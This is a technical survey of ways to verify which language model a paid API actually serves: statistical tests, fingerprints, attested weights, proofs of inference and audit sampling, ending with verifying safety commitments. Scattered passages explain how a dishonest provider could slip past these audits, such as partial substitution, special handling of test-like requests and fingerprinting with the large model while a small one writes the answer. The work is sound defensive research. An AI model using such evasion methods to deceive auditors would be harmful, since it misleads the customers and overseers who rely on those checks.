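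Simpler checks often cannot tell a model from a close variant. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that models asked about their identity usually give only their family and developer. When asked for their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, but they scored about 50%, no better than guessing, at telling a model from its 8-bit quantized copy.

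### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a different answer each time. One answer therefore proves little, and the tester has to compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that measures how much two collections differ.

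MMD needs a rule for how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues lined up two answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which they matched. If *P* is the set of answers from the claimed model and *Q* is the set from the service, then

MMD = (average similarity of two answers from *P*) + (average similarity of two answers from *Q*) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

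If both sets come from the same model, the three averages differ only by chance, and MMD is close to zero. If the service runs something else, answers tend to be more alike within each set than across the two sets, and MMD is positive.

To decide how large an MMD value has to be to look suspicious, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate MMD after each shuffle. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester flags the service. The test will still flag an honest service 5% of the time by chance, which is its false-alarm rate. The test's power is how often it catches a real difference.

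In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the MMD test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run trusted copies for comparison. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision model and the common 16-bit version. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1.

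Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. At the time, only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change the answers, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. The researchers did not share their results with any provider before publication.

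These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of what the same companies do today. But they do show that customers who bought a model by name often got noticeably different answers from those its published weights would give.

### Ranking each answer

A later method gets more information from each paid request by generating most of the answers locally. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked the service for one answer to each of 100 prompts and generated 100 answers to each prompt with their own copy of the model.

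They then used their copy to score every answer. At each point in the text, the copy ranked the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and they recorded the rank of the token that actually came next. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer with many unlikely tokens gets a high score.

For each prompt, the tester works out what share of the 100 local answers scored below the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

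*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + the sum over *i* of [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th smallest share. With a perfectly even spread, every term in the sum is zero.

Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over fractions of substituted answers ranging from none to all. A test that flagged services at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, the rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, and MMD between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither scored above 0.16 against 8-bit copies. In the experiments in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, MMD's power also stayed below 20% for quantized copies of smaller models. A provider that serves an 8-bit copy to save money will therefore often pass both tests.

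### When a substitute gives only some of the answers

A provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model, which weakens the signal more than one might expect.

Suppose a prompt asks for a yes or a no, and the claimed model says yes 70% of the time and the substitute 30%. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the claimed model agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and so do two from the substitute. An answer from the claimed model agrees with one from the substitute with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the substitute answers every request, MMD is 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.32.

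If the substitute answers a fraction *r* = 10% of requests, the service returns yes 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of the time. The gap from the claimed model is then four percentage points, which is *r* times the 40-point gap when the substitute answers every request. MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to *r*², or 1%, of its full value, from 0.32 to 0.0032.

The random error in the MMD estimate is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so a tester needs about 100 times as many answers to detect a signal 1% as large equally reliably. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, a standard formula gives about 20 answers from each side for full substitution in this example and about 2,100 for 10% substitution. By the same rule, a tester who needs 250 answers to detect full substitution would need around 25,000 to detect 10% substitution.

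*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* shows the effect in an experiment that mixed answers from 70-billion-weight Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, MMD flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest service.

A provider could also treat requests that look like tests differently from ordinary ones, in which case passing a test would be weak evidence of what other customers receive. Tests that use ordinary user questions, as the rank test does, reduce this risk but don't remove it.

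### Why honest services fail

Both tests check whether two sets of answers differ. Many things besides a model swap can change the answers, so a difference alone doesn't show the customer that the provider swapped the model.

Even a change of hardware can make these tests flag an unchanged model. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on another type of GPU, the rank test flagged them 6% to 9% of the time and MMD 8% to 14%, above the 5% target. MMD also flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer and so shifted every character by one place. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

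Faulty software can do more damage. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs in its serving systems had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different prompt length, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third interfered with how the software chose the next token. A customer who compared those answers with an older sample could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had switched to a cheaper model.

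Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model, began testing other companies' versions of it in 2025 by checking how reliably each one called outside tools. It found wide differences between vendors offering the same model. Such differences matter to customers whatever the cause, but they don't show that any vendor deliberately served a different model.

Providers also deliberately change how they run a model without changing the model itself. They add system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text), switch step-by-step reasoning on or off, or change the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested honest services running Qwen3.5-27B in nine such configurations. MMD and the rank test flagged every audit of the services with reasoning switched off.

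Collecting more data makes this problem worse. An honest service with an unusual setting gives answers that differ from the reference, and a larger sample detects that difference more reliably. When Lu and colleagues compared services only with the default configuration, quadrupling the size of the audit raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%. A tester who sends 100 times as many requests to catch 10% substitution would therefore also be more likely to accuse an honest service with an unusual setting.

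### Allowing for honest settings

Three papers from late 2026 propose newer tests. Two compare the service with many configurations of the claimed model that an honest provider might use, instead of just one. The third still uses a single configuration as its reference but makes each test very cheap.

#### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a legitimate change in settings, such as a higher temperature, shifts all the answers together, while serving a different model for some requests adds individual answers that don't fit.

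The tester runs the claimed model locally and uses it to measure how surprising each of the service's answers is. The score is

*z* = (the answer's surprise − the surprise the model expects) / (the standard deviation of that surprise)

The tester then looks for the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero on average, which removes most of the shift caused by honest settings. Finally, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3.

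To set the limit for that count, the researchers ran the claimed model in 16 to 19 honest configurations and simulated many audits of each. They found the count that 95% of audits stayed at or below for each configuration, and used the highest of these as the limit. With 200 short answers from a Qwen model, the limit was seven, so the test flags the service once eight answers look odd. If a substitute gives 10% of the answers, about 20 of the 200 come from it. As long as honest answers rarely look odd, this signal shrinks in proportion to *r*, not *r*².

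They tried the test on 26 OpenRouter endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B that appeared honest based on their documentation and a short check. It flagged none of them in more than 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. Versions of MMD and the rank test that the researchers calibrated on the same honest configurations caught none of the 10% substitutions. The requests for an audit cost up to $0.16, and the audit takes two to eight minutes on a GPU.

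The test's accuracy depends on the tester including the right configurations. The developer of the Qwen model runs its own endpoint with a penalty that discourages repeated words. The test flagged this endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers before the researchers included such penalties, and in 3.5% afterwards. It still flagged another provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% to 99% of audits.

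The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When Mei and colleagues took its answers from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the test detected at most 7% of cases, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

#### CertClaim

Lu and colleagues designed CertClaim for coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, edit and run code. The auditor first lists the configurations the provider may use, then runs coding tasks on the claimed model in each one to learn what behaviour to expect from an honest provider.

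For each configuration, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability that an honest service in that configuration would look at least as unusual as the audited one. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if every p-value is 5% or lower.

The evidence includes the order in which the agent does its work, the number of calls it makes and its answers to some separate questions. All of it has to fit the claimed model in a single configuration. Otherwise a substitute could pass because the way it worked resembled the claimed model with one system prompt, while its answers resembled that model at a different temperature.

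On Qwen3.5-27B, comparing services only with the default configuration led to false accusations in 68.6% of audits of honest providers. Comparing the same evidence with all nine configurations reduced this to 1.4%. CertClaim stayed within the researchers' limit for false accusations in all 18 combinations of model, agent program and task set. That limit allows for sampling error, so one combination passed with a measured rate of 7.1%.

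The researchers also took pairs of audits, one honest and one of a substitute, and measured how often the substitute looked more suspicious. With CertClaim, it did in 99.2% of pairs on average, while none of the older methods reached 77%. CertClaim's rate was lower, at 87.7%, when the substitute was a blend of the claimed model and a closely related one. When roughly a quarter of the traffic went to a substitute, CertClaim detected it in 71% to 100% of cases from a single batch of tasks, depending on the model.

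#### Distributional fingerprint auditing

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use much simpler questions, asking a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models' "random" choices follow stable patterns that differ from model to model.

The tester puts five such questions to the service 50 times each, or 250 requests in all. For each question, the tester compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint, using a standard chi-squared test:

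*χ*² = the sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts are those the two endpoints would produce if their answers followed the same distribution. A formula then combines the results from the five questions so that strong evidence of a difference on one can outweigh a lack of evidence on the other four.

An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis, and more than 99.5% of decisions about them were correct. That accuracy is an average over 15 substitutes and only one honest case for each model, so audits could still wrongly flag an honest provider nearly 8% of the time.

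The tester can also work out which mixture of known models best fits the counts. In simulations with a half-and-half mixture, the estimated share of substituted answers was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and three points with 200. The researchers have not yet tried this method on live services that mix models.

Miao and colleagues did not design their test to allow for legitimate changes in settings. When they kept the same model but changed its settings, even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, often caused the test to flag some models. Requests for a particular style or format caused it to flag DeepSeek's model in 99% to 100% of audits. The method is an inexpensive first check that something differs from the official service, but a customer who gets a flag would need other evidence to find out what.

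#### Who decides what counts as honest

| Test | Trusted reference | Size of one audit | Result for honest services |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gao and colleagues | Sample answers from the claimed model | About 250 requests | Flagged 8% to 14% on a different GPU |
| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | The model's weights | 100 requests | Flagged 6% to 9% on a different GPU |
| API-TAIL, Mei and colleagues | The weights, run in 16 to 19 configurations | 200 requests | Flagged at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints |
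| CertClaim, Lu and colleagues | The model in every permitted configuration | Six agent runs, plus separate questions | Within its limit in all 18 combinations |
| Fingerprint audit, Miao and colleagues | Stored answers from a trusted endpoint | 250 requests | Often flagged when settings changed |

A statistical test can't settle which configurations a provider is allowed to use. API-TAIL counts 4-bit copies of the model as honest configurations, while CertClaim treats the official 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B as a substitute. The same service could therefore pass one test and fail the other even if both tests work correctly. A customer who cares about numerical precision needs the provider to state it, ideally in the contract, before a test can show whether the provider serves the model at that precision.

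### What testers found at resellers

In the most detailed field study, *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the developers' regional restrictions. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

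The researchers tested three of the services between September and December 2025, with eight models at each. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of questions and matches its answers to the closest model in a database. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly reported a mismatch for 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so false alarms would account for about one of the eleven.

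Some matches suggest that resellers were cutting costs. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Two resellers appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its cheaper non-reasoning mode. Another reseller's behavior is harder to explain as cost-cutting. It charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its answers matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

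A match also doesn't reliably identify the substitute. At two resellers, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. Yet these endpoints scored only two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model that small would probably do far worse, so the tool may have picked the nearest entry in its database. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it.

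Even the right model can perform worse through a reseller. The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real one at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% on Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

They also ran MMD on the same endpoints, and it flagged most combinations of reseller and test set. In their trial with known models, MMD wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest endpoints and missed 18.67% of substitutes, so a pass for these resellers is weaker evidence than a failure.

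These three resellers are not typical of the whole market. The 26 endpoints in the API-TAIL study, which came from companies listed on OpenRouter, had low flag rates and showed no sign of substitution that the test could detect. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues got more mixed results with hosts of open models. They flagged a small Llama model at Nebius and Novita in more than 96% of tests, but could not tell whether the cause was quantization, software or another model. The strongest evidence of substitution so far is against sellers who hide where they get their access.

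### Why closed models are harder to test

Each of these methods needs a trusted reference. For open models, anyone with suitable hardware can get one by running the published weights. The rank test and API-TAIL require running the weights because they use the model itself to score the answers.

No outsider holds the weights of closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, so tests usually use the developer's own service as the reference, as the fingerprint audit does. This works for checking a reseller, but it can't show whether the developer is serving the model it advertises, because the developer's service is itself the reference.

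Reliable reference answers can also be difficult to get. CertClaim tested five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic through a commercial gateway. Its reference answers therefore depended on the gateway serving the models it claimed to serve, which is what such a test is meant to check.

The developer can also change its service at any time, so a reference sample collected in September may not match an honest reseller's outputs in December, especially if the model's name points to successive versions. The tester can collect new samples just before each audit, but this costs more, and many providers' terms restrict benchmarking.

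A customer can still check whether a developer's service has changed over time. Gao and colleagues suggest running the same test with the service's earlier answers as the reference. A flagged difference could come from a new version, a new system prompt or a bug like Anthropic's. The test would not show whether the service matched the advertised model at the start.

Providers can help outside testers by returning the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found to be stronger evidence than text alone. In March 2025, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens at each position, and Anthropic's returned none.

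A developer could go further and give a trusted auditor access before launch. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that the auditor train a small add-on for each model that puts a secret watermark into the summaries of its reasoning. The auditor can later check a summary for the watermark without seeing inside the service. But the watermark covers only the summary, and a provider could generate the answer with a separate system. To tie a particular answer to a particular model, the provider would have to supply evidence about the computation, such as a hash of the weights in an attestation or a proof of inference.

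## Proving which model is served

Attestation often doesn't show which model a provider is serving. The hardware measures the software that a TEE starts with, and a model server usually reads its weights from a disk afterwards. Two machines running the same serving program can therefore have the same measurement but serve different models.

Phala's *Provider Verification* lists the claims that Phala's signed receipts can support, most of which concern the hardware, its firmware and the serving software. Phala describes the origin of the weights as "not generally proven today" and tells customers to treat the value "Unknown" as not proven. When one attested gateway serves many models, the receipt records which model produced the response, but the attestation covers only the connection to the gateway.

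### Attesting the weights with Modelwrap

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, has published a design called Modelwrap that closes this gap. The TEE starts with a hash of the weights it should load and with code that rejects any other data. The hardware measures both at startup, so the attestation covers weights the machine hasn't read yet.

#### A public commitment

Modelwrap computes the hash with a Merkle tree. It splits the model into 4,096-byte blocks and hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on until a single 32-byte root hash remains. To check one block, a computer needs only the hashes along the path from that block to the root, so it doesn't have to read all 140 gigabytes of a large model first. Each block adds a 32-byte hash, so Tinfoil's disk images are about 0.8% larger than the models.

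Anyone can compute the root hash of an open model. Modelwrap downloads one exact version from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and compares the files with the site's checksums. It then packs them into a read-only disk image with a fixed layout and builds the tree. A customer who repeats these steps should get the same root hash. Building the image for Kimi K2, which is 554 gigabytes, took less than 14 minutes.

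#### Binding the hash to the server

Tinfoil puts the root hash in the kernel's startup command, which is part of the TEE's measurement. Whenever the serving program reads a block from the model disk, a Linux component called dm-verity hashes the block, computes the hashes above it in the tree and compares the result with the root hash. If they differ, the read fails. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect changes to their system files.

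Signing the model files would give less protection, because a signature shows that the files were genuine when somebody checked them, but a malicious host could alter the disk afterwards.

In Tinfoil's worst-case test, these checks made a model take about 80% longer to load from a fast disk. They don't slow down the model's answers, because the weights are already in GPU memory when it starts answering.

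#### The client's check

The customer's program checks the attestation report as usual and compares the measurement in it with the one for Tinfoil's published configuration, which includes the root hash. If someone has independently reproduced that hash from the public weights, a match shows that the TEE can load only those weights from the disk.

The customer should also check the startup settings, which the same measurement covers. vLLM, the program Tinfoil uses to serve models, can quantize weights as it loads them, so a server could read the right weight files and still run a quantized model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used this option in *DiFR* to create some of the faulty services for their experiments.

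dm-verity doesn't check the weights again once they are in memory. An intruder who could run code inside the TEE, as happened at NEAR AI, might be able to change them there. And someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a report containing any root hash.

### Proofs of inference

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model it ran, without relying on protected hardware. It first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to a specific set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

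zkLLM, a system from 2024, does this with a technique called the sumcheck protocol, which suits language models because most of their arithmetic consists of very large sums. Suppose the provider claims that a polynomial *g*, added up over every combination of *n* zeros and ones, gives the total *H*:

*H* = the sum of *g*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) over all *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ in {0, 1}

If *n* is 20, the sum has about a million terms. The provider sends a polynomial *p*(*X*), which should be the same sum with *X* in place of *b*₁. The customer checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = *H*, picks a random number *r*, and asks the provider to prove that *p*(*r*) equals the sum with *b*₁ = *r*, which has half as many terms.

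After 20 rounds, only the value of *g* at one random point is left to check, and the commitment lets the provider prove that value without revealing the weights. A provider that started with a false total would pass the check only with a very lucky random number. In practice, a hash function supplies the random numbers, so the provider can complete all the rounds alone and send a single proof.

#### What a proof costs

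Proving which model was run takes much longer than checking the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and found that the proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check, and was only 183 kilobytes long. The paper's own method took milliseconds, but it reveals and checks only the values along a sampled path through the model, so it can miss an error elsewhere.

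zkLLM is much faster than some published estimates suggest. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculated in *TOPLOC* that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take more than two weeks, and Karvonen and colleagues repeated the estimate. It assumes that each 803-second proof covers only one token. But *Sable* (2026), which describes a newer proof system, gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 picoseconds per weight per token. For 13 billion weights, that is 0.39 seconds per token, so 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes, would be enough to prove the whole answer.

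In November 2026, Anthropic and several outside researchers presented a faster system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. It can handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. According to *Sable*, FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per token for each weight used, about 1/54 of zkLLM's time, though FlashProve ran on a newer GPU.

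Producing a proof still takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text, according to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*. The overhead is now about two orders of magnitude, rather than the "several" in MIRI's paper. FlashProve's test used only 1,024 tokens, and longer texts need more computation per token. Anthropic has released the code and calls the work "intermediate progress", according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

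#### Proving a slightly different model

zkLLM and FlashProve prove the result of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Providers normally use floating-point numbers, which GPUs round at every step. The two versions can drift apart over a long answer, or when two tokens are almost equally likely. An honest provider might then be unable to prove the answer it sent.

Song's alternative lets the provider run its normal software and then prove a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee, because with the default settings a provider could do almost half of the computation wrongly without being caught. Reducing that limit to 10% means checking 2,073 samples instead of 315, which makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Even with a relaxed setting that needs only 153 samples, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450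 seconds on a GPU.

### Fingerprints and recomputation

A checker who has the weights can avoid most of this overhead by running the model again, but the outputs don't always match, even when the provider is honest. In floating-point arithmetic, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and a GPU may change the order of its additions depending on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and gave 80 different answers.

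#### TOPLOC

TOPLOC compares the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while producing each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer produces 4,096 of them per token. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. It then encodes them as a 258-byte polynomial.

The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the same 128 values. Each value is a floating-point number, with an exponent that gives its rough size and a mantissa that gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much.

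Ong and colleagues found that at most 28 exponents differed when they ran the same model on different GPUs and software, but at least 67 differed when they added a hidden instruction to praise tacos. The method made no mistakes in their main experiments, but they chose its limits after seeing the numerical differences in those experiments, so it may be less accurate elsewhere. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation.

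A TOPLOC fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the answer and use the large one only to produce the fingerprint. This would save GPU time, because a GPU often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, but it would save less than skipping the large model.

#### DiFR

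Karvonen and colleagues also check the choice of tokens. A model gives each possible next token a score. Serving programs commonly add random noise to the scores and pick the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random number generator, so a checker who knows its seed (the number that starts it) can reproduce the noise exactly.

The checker runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model. At each position, it calculates

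*δ* = (*ℓ*[*v*] + *T* × *g*[*v*]) − (*ℓ*[*c*] + *T* × *g*[*c*])

Here *ℓ* is a token's score, *g* is its noise, and *T* is the temperature. The checker would have picked token *v*, and the provider sent token *c*. If they are the same, *δ* is zero. If the checker's total is 12.31 for "big" and 12.30 for "large", and the provider sent "large", *δ* is 0.01. Rounding could easily explain a gap that small, but not a gap of four. The checker caps the largest gaps and takes the average over many tokens.

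More than 98% of the tokens from honest services matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly. It needed a few thousand tokens to detect the 8-bit copies that statistical tests on answers mostly miss. The method worked less well on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest examples came from several types of GPU, and it then couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0.

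Most services don't let customers set or see the seed. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so a customer of an open model can already use the method by requesting answers at that setting. But a dishonest provider could run the advertised model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints that compress all the activations instead of selecting the largest. These could detect a 4-bit copy of the model from two tokens and used 25% to 75% less data than existing fingerprints. They don't require a seed but, like TOPLOC's, they can't show how the provider chose the tokens.

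Customers of closed models can't use any of these methods because they don't have the weights. The provider could still use the methods to catch faults in its own servers.

### Checking a random sample

An auditor can catch a provider that cheats regularly by checking a random sample of its answers. Suppose a provider mishandles 5% of requests and an auditor checks 60 at random. The chance that all 60 were handled properly is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the auditor has a 95.4% chance of catching at least one mishandled request. For a large service, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of requests.

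This calculation assumes that each check is conclusive. If a check catches a bad answer only with probability *d*, and a fraction *α* of answers are bad, then the chance of catching at least one in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *αd*)ⁿ

With *α* = 5% and *d* = 1%, 60 checks would have only a 3% chance of success, and the auditor would need about 6,000 to reach 95%.

The provider must also be unable to tell which requests an auditor will check. If the provider serves a different model to only one small customer, a sample of the whole service will probably miss the substitution, so that customer would need a sample of its own requests.

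#### IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to closed models. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision weights. As it answers each request, it records the scores behind each token choice and sends a commitment to those scores with the answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the answers, when the provider can no longer change the scores.

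The provider then has to prove how much those scores differ from the ones the full-precision model would have given. For LLaMA3-70B, even an honest 16-bit service differed by more than a set amount at 0.017% of tokens, compared with 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for the much smaller LLaMA3-8B. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens differ by more than that amount.

A single check caught 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit copy. If 5% of requests went to the substitute model, an auditor would need about 140 checks to have a 95% chance of detecting the smaller model and about 4,600 to detect the 8-bit copy, at the lowest detection rate for each.

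Running thousands of checks a day makes false alarms more of a concern. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers would be flagged, a rate they extrapolated from tests of only thousands of answers. At 3,000 checks a day, an honest provider would still have up to a 3% chance of being flagged at least once on any given day. They therefore propose rejecting a provider only after four flags in a day. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches 1% of the bad answers, it has about a 35% chance of reaching four flags on any given day. Within a month, it is almost certain to do so at least once.

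Recording the scores reduced the service's output by 1% or less. The provider has to store up to about a kilobyte per token until the deadline for requesting an audit passes, which might conflict with a strict promise of zero data retention.

The prototype aims to avoid GPU TEEs, but it produces its proofs inside an Intel TDX machine, so an auditor who accepts them has to trust Intel's TEE. Producing the proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer on a GPU. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust Intel's TEE but require more computation.

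#### Checking an ordinary GPU from a TEE

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses a CPU's TEE to check an unprotected GPU as it runs. The design builds on earlier systems that check matrix multiplication with Freivalds' algorithm. If the GPU returns *C* as the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, the TEE picks a random vector *r* and compares *Cr* with *A*(*Br*). This takes far less computation than multiplying *A* by *B*, and repeating it with new vectors makes an undetected error very unlikely. With floating-point numbers, the comparison must allow for rounding.

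One method for verifying a model's computation on an unprotected GPU was about 100 times faster than the zero-knowledge proof system zkLLM in its developers' tests. However, it checks only that the computation is correct. The GPU can still expose the prompt, so a customer who also wants privacy would need something else.

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | Accuracy | Whom or what the checker must trust |
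|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelwrap | An attestation and the root hash | Loading takes about 80% longer | Exact for data read from the disk | The chipmakers and the attested software |
| FlashProve | A proof and the commitment | 71 to 93 times as long as reading the text | Exact for a whole-number version of the model | The proof system and its software |
| TOPLOC | The weights, prompt, answer and fingerprint | 8 bytes per token, and one run for the checker | No errors in the main tests, but weak on 8-bit copies | The checker's own copy of the model |
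| DiFR, using tokens | The weights, prompt, answer and seed | One run for the checker | 4-bit copies detected with 300 tokens | The checker's own copy, and the provider to use the agreed sampling method |
| IMMACULATE | A commitment, and proofs for sampled answers | Up to 1% of output, plus slow proofs for the sample | 1.3% to 99% of bad answers caught per check | The auditor and, in the prototype, Intel |

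### What a hash of secret weights is worth

Modelwrap also works for private models. The model's owner builds the disk image from the secret weights, and the root hash appears in the attestation. A customer who sees the same root hash in October and December knows that the TEE loaded the same weights both times. The commitment used in a proof of inference provides the same evidence.

Comparing hashes of a model's weights would help when customers suspect that the model has become worse since launch, a complaint that neither they nor the provider can easily settle now. If the hash hasn't changed, the provider hasn't swapped or retrained the model, and the cause must be something else, perhaps the system prompt or the serving software. If the hash has changed, the customer learns only that the weights are different. The new weights could be a quantized copy or an improvement.

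But the hash doesn't show whether the model is any good. A provider could commit to a small, cheap model, sell it as a more capable one and pass every check. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a zero-knowledge proof can be valid even when the model's weights make the computation trivial.

The hash becomes more informative if an evaluator the customer trusts tests the model and publishes the results with the hash. The evaluator would have to confirm that the hash belongs to the weights it tested, since a provider could otherwise supply one model for the evaluation and the hash of another. The results would apply only to those weights, so a retrained or quantized version would need a new evaluation.

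A model's settings also affect its answers, so Song's design includes the hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rule in the same commitment as the weights. The provider can't change any of these without changing the model's published identifier.

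## Verifying safety commitments beyond privacy

AI companies make many promises about safety, such as that a filter screens dangerous requests, that they tested a model before releasing it, or that they will limit some kinds of training. An evaluator who tests a model and publishes the results with a hash of its weights is already helping to verify such a promise. The methods that check promises about prompts can also check some safety promises, depending on how much of the company each promise covers.

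### Five commitments, from one request to a whole company

| Commitment | What a checker has to examine | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| A stated filter ran on this request | One request on one machine | An attestation of the filter's code, tied to the answer |
| The model that answers is the one evaluators tested | The weights in the test and on the machine that answers | Matching hashes of the weights, attested in both places |
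| The evaluation gave the reported score | One run of one test | An attestation of the test, the model and the result |
| Training stayed within a limit | Every chip that contributed, over weeks or months | Training records that an inspector can partly repeat |
| No undeclared model runs elsewhere | Every computer the company could use | Chip inventories, inspections and insiders, none of them conclusive |

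Evidence from one attested machine can show whether a provider kept a commitment about a filter, a deployed model or a test score, as long as the commitment concerns a single event. It can show that a filter ran on a particular request, but not that the filter runs on every request, because one unfiltered server anywhere in the company would break that commitment. Phala's breach came through a server in a developer mode, which shows how easily one machine can differ from the rest.

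A commitment to limit training may be only partly verifiable. If a company declares a training run, records from the chips involved may show how large it was, but they can't show that the company didn't train the model further on other chips.

### Showing that a guardrail ran

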